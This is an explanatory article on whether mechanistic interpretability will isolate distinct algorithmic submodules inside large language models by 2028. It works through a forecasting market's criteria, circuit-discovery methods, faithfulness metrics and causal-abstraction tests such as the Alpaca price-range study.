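# Whether interpretability will find distinct algorithmic submodules inside large language models by the late 2020s

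## What the question asks, and what a reader needs to know first

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a large body of it. The procedures it uses to add two numbers or put a list in order emerge during training, as patterns in billions of numbers. Developers design the training process but don't write these procedures. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. It also reports broad agreement that how to break a network down correctly remains a central open problem. It is therefore unsettled whether large models contain parts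 that someone could separate and name, as a programmer can with a function in a program.

Forecasters can bet on a version of this question, mostly with play money, in the Manifold market *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* Vincent Luczkow, who posts on the site as vluzko, wrote the market's question.

### The five conditions

Luczkow asks whether researchers will be able to examine a language model and extract a sub-module that accomplishes an understandable task. His examples of such tasks are addition, inference on a decision tree (reaching an answer through a branching series of simple tests) and quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. His terms come to five conditions:

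1. Isolation: researchers can pick the part out of the model, and it does its job when they run it on its own. Luczkow's example is a set of neurons drawn from several layers.
2. An understandable task: people can say what the part does, in terms like those of the three examples.
3. Proof of use: researchers show that the model itself relies on the part, in some interpretable way.
4. A capable enough model: the work concerns a language model at least as capable as one that Luczkow calls "OPT-3 66B".
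5. Ten submodules: the work identifies at least ten such parts, or one part together with a proof that no others exist.

To test whether a model uses a part that appears to implement quicksort, Luczkow suggests editing the part so that it sorts in reverse, then asking the model for sorted data. A list that comes out backwards but otherwise intact is much better evidence than a model that stops sorting when the part is deleted. Deletion shows only that the model needs the part, and a part that only detects the word "sort" would pass that test too. The edit could still succeed on a part that only sets the sorting direction for the rest of the model. Running the part in isolation would rule this out, because such a part would sort nothing on its own.

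The alternative to finding ten submodules is almost certainly harder, because proving that a model contains only one would require accounting for everything else in it. Ten is therefore the practical target, but Luczkow gives no rule for counting. Ten components that each look up a different kind of fact might count as ten submodules or as one submodule with ten settings. He refers throughout to "an LLM" and "the work" in the singular, which suggests that the ten should come from one model, but he does not rule out combining results from separate teams.

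### What the wording leaves open

"By 2028" most naturally means before 1 January 2028, a little under fifteen months from October 2026. Luczkow's wording in other questions supports this reading, though it doesn't settle what he means here. He has written "by (start of) 2024" and "by start of 2026", and he used "before the end of 2024" in a question about competitive programming when he wanted to include the whole year. If he means the end of 2028, researchers have another year.

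How much entanglement Luczkow will tolerate matters more. A commenter, jonsimon, expected researchers to find subnetworks that are more active on certain kinds of task but have no clean borders. Many components would each contribute a little, so an extracted part that left them all out could not do the task, and one that included them all would be most of the network. Luczkow replied that such a finding would most likely resolve the question NO, but that it "would depend on exactly how tangled up everything is". He would presumably accept a part that reproduces 95 per cent of the model's answers with 2 per cent of its components and reject one that needs half the network, but he gave no threshold, so he would have to judge the cases in between.

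Luczkow will resolve the question N/A, which on Manifold cancels the bets, if it turns out to be ill-posed in a way that minor changes cannot fix. His reply to jonsimon suggests that he would count a model too tangled to divide into distinct parts as a negative answer, not as a sign that the question is ill-posed. He also kept the right to refine the criteria until 2026, a period that has now ended. The terms given here are those on Manifold in October 2025.

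### How capable the model must be

No model called OPT-3 exists. The name probably combines GPT-3, OpenAI's series of models, with OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers), a series Meta AI released in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the series as an attempt to roughly match the performance and sizes of the GPT-3 models while letting researchers study the weights. The OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and one has 66 billion, so Luczkow almost certainly meant that one.

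His condition concerns capability, not size, and OPT-66B is weak by current standards. *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automated entry on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, lists its scores on a public leaderboard. The table compares some of them with the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | What it measures | OPT-66B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and professional knowledge, four choices | 26.99% | 25% |
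| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems, free answer | 1.14% | about 0% |
| ARC | Science questions, mostly four choices | 46.33% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the sensible continuation of a passage | 76.25% | 25% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word in a sentence refers to | 70.01% | 50% |

OPT-66B scores barely above chance on MMLU and solves about one GSM8K problem in ninety. Small open models released since 2024, with two or three billion parameters, generally do far better on both. But OPT-66B does respectably on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test fluency and common sense more than knowledge or calculation, and a very small modern model could score lower on them. Whether such a model qualifies would then depend on which tests Luczkow chose to weigh. In a separate question, he set a stricter standard, asking whether a language model that cost under $100,000 to train and run would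 outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 "on all benchmarks" by the end of 2024. The 2028 question has no such phrase, so a model that is better overall should be enough.

The condition still excludes a good deal of research. Because large models are so complex, some interpretability researchers have worked on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, or on toy networks they train for a single task. Even a complete success on either would not count here, though a result on a current open model of modest size very likely would.

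### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OPT-66B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *OPT* information page. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give its prediction of the next token.

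*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back without overwriting what was there. Every layer has two stages, attention and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at token $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which expresses what token $i$ is looking for, and for each token $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $k_j = W_K x_j$, which expresses what that token offers. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and turns the results into proportions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. It then gathers information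 in those proportions and adds the following to the stream at token $i$:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

(The formula leaves out a scaling factor and a normalisation step.) The keys and queries determine where the head takes information from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and in what form it passes that on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so researchers can study each without the other.

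An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (in the OPT models, one that changes negative values to zero), and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found MLP layers much harder to interpret than attention heads and built most of their analysis on tiny models that had no MLP layers.

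Much of the difficulty comes from the size of a qualifying model. Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 attention heads each, or 4,608 heads in total, and a residual stream with 9,216 dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would give the model about 2.4 million neurons.

Because a head's output is one term in a sum, a researcher can subtract it without changing the other terms in that layer. But later layers then receive a different sum, so their outputs may change too.

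### Weights, activations and experiments on them

A language model's weights are its parameters, which stay the same after training whatever the user types. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt. Researchers with access to an open model can read all of its weights and activations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and observes that it still doesn't explain how the model works.

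Researchers can also intervene by changing a model's weights, which affects every later input, or its activations, which affects only a single run. An ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as its average, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. Suppose a model answers 17 to "12 + 5" and 21 to "12 + 9". A researcher records the activations from the run on "12 + 9", then runs the model on "12 + 5" and replaces one component's activation with the recorded value. If the answer changes from 17 to 21, that component carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the answer stays the same, the information probably travelled by another path.

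"Probably" is needed because experiments on trained networks can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, so knocking out one leaves the behaviour in place. In other cases, researchers deactivated a part and found that other components changed their behaviour and took over its function. Researchers have also seen models follow different procedures on variations of the same task, for no obvious reason. Because of duplication and self-repair, an ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged is weak evidence that the removed part was idle. And if a model adds in different ways for different prompts, extracting one adding mechanism captures only part of how it adds.

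### Why single neurons make poor parts

Sharkey and colleagues argue that none of the units that the architecture supplies (neurons, attention heads and layers) works well for a search. Layers are too coarse, and individual heads and neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The neuron was not detecting some subtle resemblance among them. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 different relations, and nobody can interpret it as it is.

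The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that represents one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French". A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more at nearly right angles. If only a few features are active at any moment, a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. Sharkey and colleagues note that superposition is still a hypothesis. It may describe how networks represent things, or it may only be a useful way for researchers to think about them.

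If the superposition hypothesis is right, a search for clean submodules among neurons will probably fail even in a model that has them, because the submodules don't correspond to separate groups of neurons. Many researchers therefore look for a learned basis, a new set of directions that a training procedure chooses so that only a few are active on any one input. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network. One commenter on Manifold asked Luczkow whether a submodule that appears only in such a basis would count, but as of October 2025 he had not answered.

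His wording allows a submodule to be defined in a learned basis instead of as a set of neurons. He mentions neurons only as something that a submodule "could be", and requires that the part be identifiable and run on its own. The architecture also supports this reading. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing anything the model does, so it would be odd to insist on the original coordinates. The harder problem is that a learned basis belongs to an auxiliary network and only approximates the model. A sceptic may fairly ask whether a part extracted from that approximation is a part of the model.

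### Circuits, submodules and algorithms

The idea that one can read procedures off a network's weights goes back to the same article by Olah and colleagues, published in March 2020. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their main example was a family of neurons in an image network that detect curves at different angles. They traced how the network builds these from simpler line and curve detectors. As a check, they built a replacement with weights set by hand, and it mimicked the original neurons fairly closely. This is an early instance of the kind of proof Luczkow wants. But they also found a long tail of smaller connections whose role they did not understand, which is the trouble jonsimon predicted. The following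 year, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, starting with transformers of at most two layers.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Later researchers have used attention heads or whole MLP layers as the nodes. In both cases, a circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour. A circuit need not be separable, whereas a submodule, as the 2028 question requires it, must still work when separated from the rest of the model. A circuit's components may serve many other behaviours, and they may depend on the rest of the model to supply their inputs in the right form.

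An algorithm is a procedure, not a piece of the network. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the standard definition, a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. They place it within a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. For a model that sorts lists, the computational level is the goal of returning the same items in order. The algorithmic level is the sequence of steps, which might be quicksort, merge sort or something that no textbook contains. The implementation level is the particular heads, neurons and weights that carry out the steps. Circuits belong to the implementation level, and Eberle and colleagues complain that interpretability research has concentrated there, often without a clear hypothesis about the algorithm.

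Luczkow's examples fall on different levels, since addition is a goal that many algorithms can reach and quicksort is one particular algorithm. His reversal test does not distinguish between algorithms. Quicksort and merge sort both work by comparing items, and if a researcher flips the comparison, both return the list backwards. The test can therefore show that a part sorts, but not how. On a literal reading that is enough, because the second condition requires only that the task be understandable, not the method. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the kind in which 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock). Researchers knew its task from the outset but understood its method only in retrospect. It used Fourier transforms, a technique from signal processing, where a person would simply carry.

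## Finding circuits by removing and swapping components

One way to look for a circuit is to choose something a model does and find out which components the behaviour depends on. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow that several teams had followed by then. Applied to making a verb agree with its subject, it goes like this:

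1. Choose a task, contrasting prompts and a score. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". The first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one. The score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".
2. Choose the units. Most researchers use attention heads and whole MLP layers, along with the connections between them.
3. Patch each unit in turn. On the clean prompt, swap in the unit's activation from the corrupted prompt, and keep the unit if the score changes by more than a set threshold.
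4. Test the kept set. Run the clean prompt again, this time patching everything outside the set. If the score barely moves, the set is a candidate circuit.

Researchers can patch a single connection because each component in a transformer reads the sum of the outputs before it. They can corrupt what one head sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the test in step 4 as a rule for the input to each component $v$:

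$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big( i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \big)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. Including every connection gives the model's normal run on the clean prompt, and including none gives its run on the corrupted prompt.

### The indirect-object circuit

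In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues used patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The team measured this preference by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. For comparison, they used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

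They worked backwards from the output. They patched each head's direct effect on the answer and found three heads, in the tenth and eleventh of the model's twelve layers, that attend to "Mary" and copy it. They called these heads name movers. To check that the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

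The next question was why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching their queries led to four heads in the eighth and ninth layers that turn the name movers' attention away from John. These four heads depend on earlier ones that detect that "John" has already appeared. They mostly pass along the position of the first "John", which a programmer would call a pointer, and to a lesser extent the name itself.

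The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues put its size at 1.1 per cent of the model, but they counted each head separately at each token position. The circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads.

They then set three standards for a circuit. Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference after replacing each removed head with its average output on the three-name sentences.

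A faithful circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's score.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms side by side, and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful, but if a researcher deleted that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would carry on. So for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

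$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. There are too many subsets to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small values, but a search for the worst case found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. The circuit was therefore incomplete.

Minimality requires every component $v$ to matter. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

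$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first exposes components that would otherwise have duplicates covering for them. Every component in the circuit passed, though the bar was low: some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

If this account is right and the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

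### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole model and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it cuts the incoming connections one at a time by patching them with corrupted activations. It then uses the KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. ACDC makes a cut permanent if it increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

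The team tried ACDC on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and it failed in some settings.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every connection it tests. Larger models have more connections, and each run costs more. Edge attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, avoids most of this cost by using a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the task, would change with a small change in each activation. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes this rate for every component in a single backward pass. Multiplying it by the size of the swap gives an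 estimate of what each patch would do:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of component $v$. One run on the corrupted prompt, one on the clean prompt and one backward pass therefore yield estimates for all 32,491 connections that Hanna and colleagues count in GPT-2 small.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the two prompts. If the loss is flat near the clean prompt but rises sharply further on, the gradient is close to zero and the method misses an important connection. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

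$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the vectors for the two prompts as they enter the model. Five points were enough. On subject-verb agreement, plain edge attribution found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, largely because it scored one essential connection into the first MLP layer too low. The version with integrated gradients avoided this error. But on the indirect-object task, circuits from both versions levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching passed 80 per cent.

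### Results on larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. (A second track of the benchmark looks for individual variables inside a model.) They measure faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. They compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and take the area between the resulting curve and 1. A lower score is better. The table gives scores for the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B.

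| Task | Random circuits | Attribution by component | Attribution by connection | The same, with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, answer in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| School science, easy | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| School science, harder | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

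Integrated gradients did best on average across the models, but not on every task in Llama. All the methods did worse on science questions than on arithmetic, perhaps because answering a science question draws on many kinds of knowledge.

The low scores are weak evidence about small circuits, because large circuits account for most of the area. An arithmetic score that rounds to 0.00 implies that a circuit with a tenth of the connections comes within about 7 per cent of the model, but a circuit with a hundredth of the connections could still miss by two thirds. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method scored 0.81 at ranking the true connections above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

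The benchmark's public leaderboard stayed open to new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable both did particularly well in a competition built on the benchmark. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from known circuits to predict new ones, so that researchers do not have to repeat the search for every model and task. The network's preliminary results are competitive with those of existing methods.

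The best-known circuit study at the scale of OPT-66B is the earlier *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). It examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, gets from knowing the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question to giving the right letter. Activation patching and related techniques worked at this size, and the team used them to find a small set of heads and MLP layers that produce the letter. They could greatly compress the queries, keys and values of the "correct letter" heads without loss of performance, and the queries and keys seemed partly to represent an item's place in a list. But place in the list explained only part of what the heads did when the team replaced the usual labels with random ones.

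### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the team added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers and the other four had done something different. The team suspected, but did not test, that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours models that still work when parts are missing.

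Self-repair of this kind can mislead any method that removes components one at a time. Mueller and colleagues raise a similar worry about exact patching, which measures each connection separately and so may not predict what happens when several are removed at once. On the indirect-object task in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact patching did worse than attribution with integrated gradients (0.49 against 0.02), though they also ran exact patching on fewer examples. One remedy is to learn an on-off mask over all the connections together. The method in their benchmark that does this was competitive but did not come first, and it needed too much memory for the larger models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows that the effect of patching one pathway can also depend on another pathway that enters the same component. Nobody has yet shown that a search can reliably find all the backup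 components in a large model.

### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit. These include whether to remove components or connections, whether to do so at every token, and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

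The choice of method changed the results a great deal. Wang and colleagues had measured 87 per cent faithfulness by replacing whole heads with averages. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They considered this the better test because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages gave lower scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average was partly the result of very high scores offsetting very low ones.

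Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different abilities. Replacing a head's output with zeros destroys all the information in it, including that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only which name it should be. A circuit tested with averages therefore only has to choose between names, while one tested with zeros must also detect that the sentence needs a name. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three automatic methods had failed to recover the correct circuits, but all three recovered them perfectly when the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the search.

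The benchmark deals with the problem by fixing the corrupted prompt for every example. This makes methods comparable, though the chosen prompts may not be the right ones. Some later researchers justify their measure before they search for a circuit. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of how an irrelevant number in a prompt can sway a model's answer, first checks that its score tracks the behaviour.

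### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six known circuits through three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
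- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. In toy models, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one for identifying indirect objects and one for greater-than comparisons, failed every test. Removing about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or half of those in the greater-than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

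Failing the equivalence test is not very damaging, because a circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every example would fail, yet Luczkow might well accept it. Failing the independence test matters more, because it means the rest of the model still carries information about the task. But the circuits were far from arbitrary, since both of those in GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model.

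Mueller and colleagues cite these tests. Their benchmark plots a curve over many circuit sizes instead of judging a single circuit, and it gives higher scores to methods that find small circuits. This is a better way to compare methods, but it does not show that any particular circuit is complete.

### How such circuits fare against the five conditions

Isolation is the hardest condition for these circuits to meet. When researchers "run the circuit", they usually run the whole model and replace the outputs of the parts outside the circuit with activations from another prompt. If they used fixed averages instead, they could in principle store those numbers and discard the parts that produced them. Wang and colleagues used a separate set of averages for each sentence template, but they left all the MLP layers running. The model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed,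 so the 26 heads could not find an indirect object on their own.

The second condition is easier to meet because researchers start with an understandable task, but they still have to work out what each component contributes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still depends largely on people, though software increasingly handles the search.

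Patching is best suited to the third condition, proof of use, because it shows that the model's answer depends on the circuit. The experiment with repeated names also shows that an account of a circuit can predict new errors. To show that a component runs a particular algorithm, researchers need a stricter kind of patching, the interchange intervention, in which they use the algorithm to predict the new output in advance.

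Model size is no longer an obstacle. Llama-3.1 8B almost certainly meets the fourth condition, because it answered 79 per cent of the harder science questions in the benchmark correctly. OPT-66B answered 46 per cent correctly on a version of the test that was scored differently.

Researchers could also produce ten circuits quickly by running an automatic search on ten tasks. That would satisfy the fifth condition only if the circuits were distinct parts of the model, which searching on each task separately does not test. The condition could also be met by finding one submodule and proving that no others exist, but this method is far from providing such a proof because it cannot yet guarantee that it has found all of a single circuit.

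## Testing whether a component runs a particular algorithm

Activation patching can show that a model's answer depends on a component, but many different algorithms could use that component. To tell them apart, researchers specify one algorithm beforehand and use it to predict exactly how the answer will change when they swap an activation. This kind of test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides it into three stages. Researchers first write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each from the ones before it. They then look for places in the network that might hold those variables, and finally swap values to see whether the places behave as the variables should.

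If the test succeeds, the algorithm is a simplified description of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, breaks the simplification into three operations: removing the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, merging each remaining group of neurons into one variable, and merging ranges of activation values into symbols such as "true" and "false".

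### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 0 to 9. A person might add $x$ and $y$ first, then add $z$. A causal model of this procedure has one intermediate variable, $S = x + y$, and an output, $S + z$. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores $S$ at location $L$.

The test needs two inputs, here a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 5, 6). For the source, $S$ is 4 + 5 = 9. Running the algorithm on the base with $S$ set to 9 returns 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, the researcher records the activations at $L$ while it processes the source, inserts them while it processes the base, and checks whether it outputs 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The correct sums are 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident.

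This particular pair has a weakness, however. Each source number is three more than its counterpart in the base, so the network would answer 12 whichever two numbers it had added at $L$. Changing the source to (4, 6, 5) separates the possibilities:

| What $L$ holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $x$ alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + z$ | (4 + 5) + 2 = 11 |
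| $y + z$ | 1 + (6 + 5) = 12 |
| $x + y$ | (4 + 6) + 3 = 13 |
| The full sum | 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 |

For the algorithm to be an exact description, the network must match it for every base $b$ and source $s$:

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and each subscript means "with this value taken from the run on $s$". The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs. A trained network rarely matches the algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the proportion of pairs on which it does, called interchange intervention accuracy.

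Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which researchers train a small separate model to predict a quantity from the network's activations. A probe might recover $x + y$ from activations that the network doesn't use to compute its answer. Those activations would fail the interchange test, because swapping them would leave the answer unchanged.

### Learning what to swap

Because of superposition, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a network that has two hidden neurons and reports whether two inputs are both true. A positive output means "true", and any other output means "false". The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the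 two. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Replacing the base's first value with the source's should change the answer to "true", but replacing the first neuron's value gives an output of about −0.26. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate and rotates back, the output is about 0.08, which shows that the network does hold the variable, spread across both neurons.

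Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at one place in the base and source runs, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The swap replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + RR^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

which exchanges only the part of the activation that lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by those columns. A training procedure adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

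Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small feed-forward network decided whether two pairs of objects were alike, with the objects equal in both pairs or different in both. In the other, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned for the task, judged whether one sentence implied another. In the language model, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", split on closer analysis into two parts that each recorded only which word was present. The swaps had worked even though the model had not yet computed the relation at that point.

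In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total. Between those layers, every partial sum was only a partly accurate description of what the network held. The sum of the first two numbers fit best, probably because attention cannot reach later tokens, so the model cannot use the third number while it processes the second. What a layer held seemed to depend on the input, and the network did not finish one step before beginning the next.

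One hypothesis, that a layer held the full total, scored perfectly at every layer. This result was almost guaranteed, because swapping everything that determines the answer always swaps the answer, and it reveals nothing about the steps. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure a hypothesis by its strength as well as its accuracy, where strength is the share of inputs for which it proposes some real intermediate step. They also let different inputs follow different algorithms. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one such combination covered 88 per cent of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each algorithm alone covered less than half. Combining algorithms makes the account of the network more complicated, however, and with enough exceptions it would no longer be recognisable as an algorithm.

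### The Alpaca study

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a general-purpose language model for what they believed was the first time. They chose Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if a price fell between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Their version of the search, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

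They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task. The table shows each algorithm's highest accuracy across the places they searched, and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Intermediate variable in the proposed algorithm | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
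| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together, as one range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

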